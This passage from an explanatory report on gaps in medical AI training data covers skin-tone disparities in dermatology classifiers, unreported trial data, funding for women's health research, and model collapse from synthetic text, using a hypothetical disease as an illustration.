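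None of the studies described here tested whether a better filter improves answers about women's health. Both versions of C4 are public, so researchers could train the same model on each and compare the results. The models would have to be large enough to learn rare facts.

### How dermatologists narrowed a similar gap

The best evidence that new data can close a gap comes from skin cancer. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested three programs that classify skin lesions in photographs as benign or malignant. They used 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics, all with biopsy diagnoses, and matched patients with light and dark skin by diagnosis, age and sex where possible.

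The scores below are areas under the curve. A score of 1 means the classifier always rates a malignant lesion as more suspicious than a benign one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Classifier | Original test | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, after retraining | Dark skin, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | Not retrained | Not retrained |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
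| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

All three classifiers did worse on dark skin, where DeepDerm was no better than guessing. The team could retrain two of them, and after further training on the diverse photographs, both did about equally well on light and dark skin. DeepDerm also improved on light skin, so part of the gain probably came from adapting to Stanford's photographs and its mix of diseases. Without the new images, training methods designed to make DeepDerm fairer had not narrowed the gap.

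This remedy was possible because the photographs and biopsies already existed. Stanford's clinics routinely photographed lesions before a biopsy, so the team could search ten years of records for patients with dark skin. The biopsies also provided a reference that didn't depend on visual judgment of the lesion. The majority verdict of three dermatologists who judged the photographs identified 72% of cancers on light skin but only 59% on dark skin. If the team had used those verdicts as labels, the new data would have carried over some of the old gap.

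A hospital could do the same for Tarn disease if its doctors had recorded each woman's first symptom. If they had asked only about numb fingers, its records would have the same gap as the published research.

Later work confirmed the finding but did not solve the problem. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) reproduced both the difference by skin tone and the improvement after retraining. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* cited the same lesson and described a system trained on 31,219 diverse images, but the system chose the correct label out of nine for only 47% of test images. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pooled results from many studies, still found a gap of 0.07 in the area under the curve.

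Unfamiliar diseases may be a bigger obstacle than skin tone. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) reports that a classifier matched dermatologists' accuracy on new patients after its developers adjusted it to the mix of conditions expected among them. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) found that the average accuracy per category of a classifier trained on skin cancer fell from 0.62 to 0.21 when most conditions were not cancers. Across four models, the differences between skin tones were 0.10–0.18.

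Those skin-tone figures are uncertain. Each is the best group's score minus the worst group's, which can't be negative, so chance alone would produce some difference. Each group also had only 55–77 test images.

Kunwor and colleagues found that two models already trained on a wide range of skin conditions did as well with ten labelled images per category as with the full training set, or slightly better. The cancer classifier scored only 0.19 with ten images. A small amount of new data may therefore be enough for a model already trained broadly on the subject.

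General chatbots can now read medical images too. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 460 lesions and found no consistent decline on darker skin. But from magnified photographs alone, the model correctly separated malignant from benign lesions only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall for any group. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) found that two other models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, did worst on the darkest skin type.

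Suitable images are still scarce. The dataset for the GPT-5.2 test covers 5,240 lesions, only six of them on skin in the darkest class.

### New measurements and unreported data

Medical data can contain information that no one has noticed. In 2018, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google reported in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* that a model could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, with an area under the curve of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known that these photographs contained this information. The model could learn the pattern because the researchers had photographs from more than 280,000 patients and a record of each patient's sex.

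This is an exception to the rule that a model can't learn a fact no document states. The cameras had captured the difference even though no paper described it. A language model trained only on papers about the eye could not have found it.

Unreported trial results are often easier to recover, because someone with the study's files may be able to count the outcomes by sex in minutes, without any AI. The usual obstacles are access, privacy and the cost of preparing old data. Once researchers publish the separate figures, search tools can find them and developers can include them in future training data.

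In *From margins to momentum*, Rawal and Chou recommend this kind of reanalysis for conditions such as heart disease, along with searching doctors' notes for patterns. They also suggest that AI-generated data can help fill gaps where real data is scarce, which is less convincing. Artificial patients can help developers test software or share data without exposing real people. But if a model generated women with Tarn disease from men's records, most of the women would have numb fingers because most of the men did.

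Some gaps need new research, and funding for it has been uneven. In October 2024 ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, awarded about $110 million to 23 teams for two years of work on women's health. In August 2025 the Gates Foundation promised $2.5 billion by 2030 for research on subjects including pregnancy, contraception and gynaecological health. That is about $500 million a year over five years, compared with the roughly $3 billion a year in NIH grants that the National Academies counted.

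Existing studies can also lose support. In April 2025 the US health department moved to end contracts with the regional centres of the Women's Health Initiative, which has followed many of its more than 160,000 participants since the 1990s. The department reversed the decision within days. Closing a long-running study is especially harmful because researchers can't go back and collect data for the years they missed.

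New funding will fill only the gaps that researchers choose to study. For example, a research programme on pregnancy won't show whether women need a different dose of a sleeping pill than men.

### Model-written text in future corpora

As models write more of the web, their errors can enter the text that trains later models. Rare facts are the most likely to be lost. Suppose only one document in a large corpus states a fact, and a model writes a new corpus of the same size by copying documents from the old one at random, with repeats allowed. The chance that the fact disappears is about 37%, or about 2% if four documents state it. A model that always gives the most common answer would remove the fact immediately.

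In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models, each on text written by the one before. The text got worse with each generation, and their theory predicts that rare content disappears first. Keeping 10% of the original human text greatly reduced the damage.

In practice, developers usually add new text to old text instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied that case. In a simple statistical model, the error after n rounds was n times the original error if each round replaced the data. If each round added the same amount of data to what was already there, the error was at most

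original error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum never exceeds 1.65, no matter how many rounds there are. Experiments with small language models also showed no collapse when the old data stayed in the corpus.

That is good evidence against a general collapse, but an average error is little help in judging what happens to a fact that appears in 1% of the relevant documents. If models added another 4,000 pages giving numb fingers as the first sign of Tarn disease, the 60 documents with the women's symptom would all remain, but their share would fall from 1.5% to 0.7%.

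Checking synthetic text before training can help. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that discarding poor examples could prevent the decline, even with an imperfect checker. But checking trillions of tokens is expensive, and the checker needs a reliable source. A checker that compared each new page on Tarn disease with the published papers would catch an invented symptom, but it would approve an accurate summary of papers that treat men as the default.
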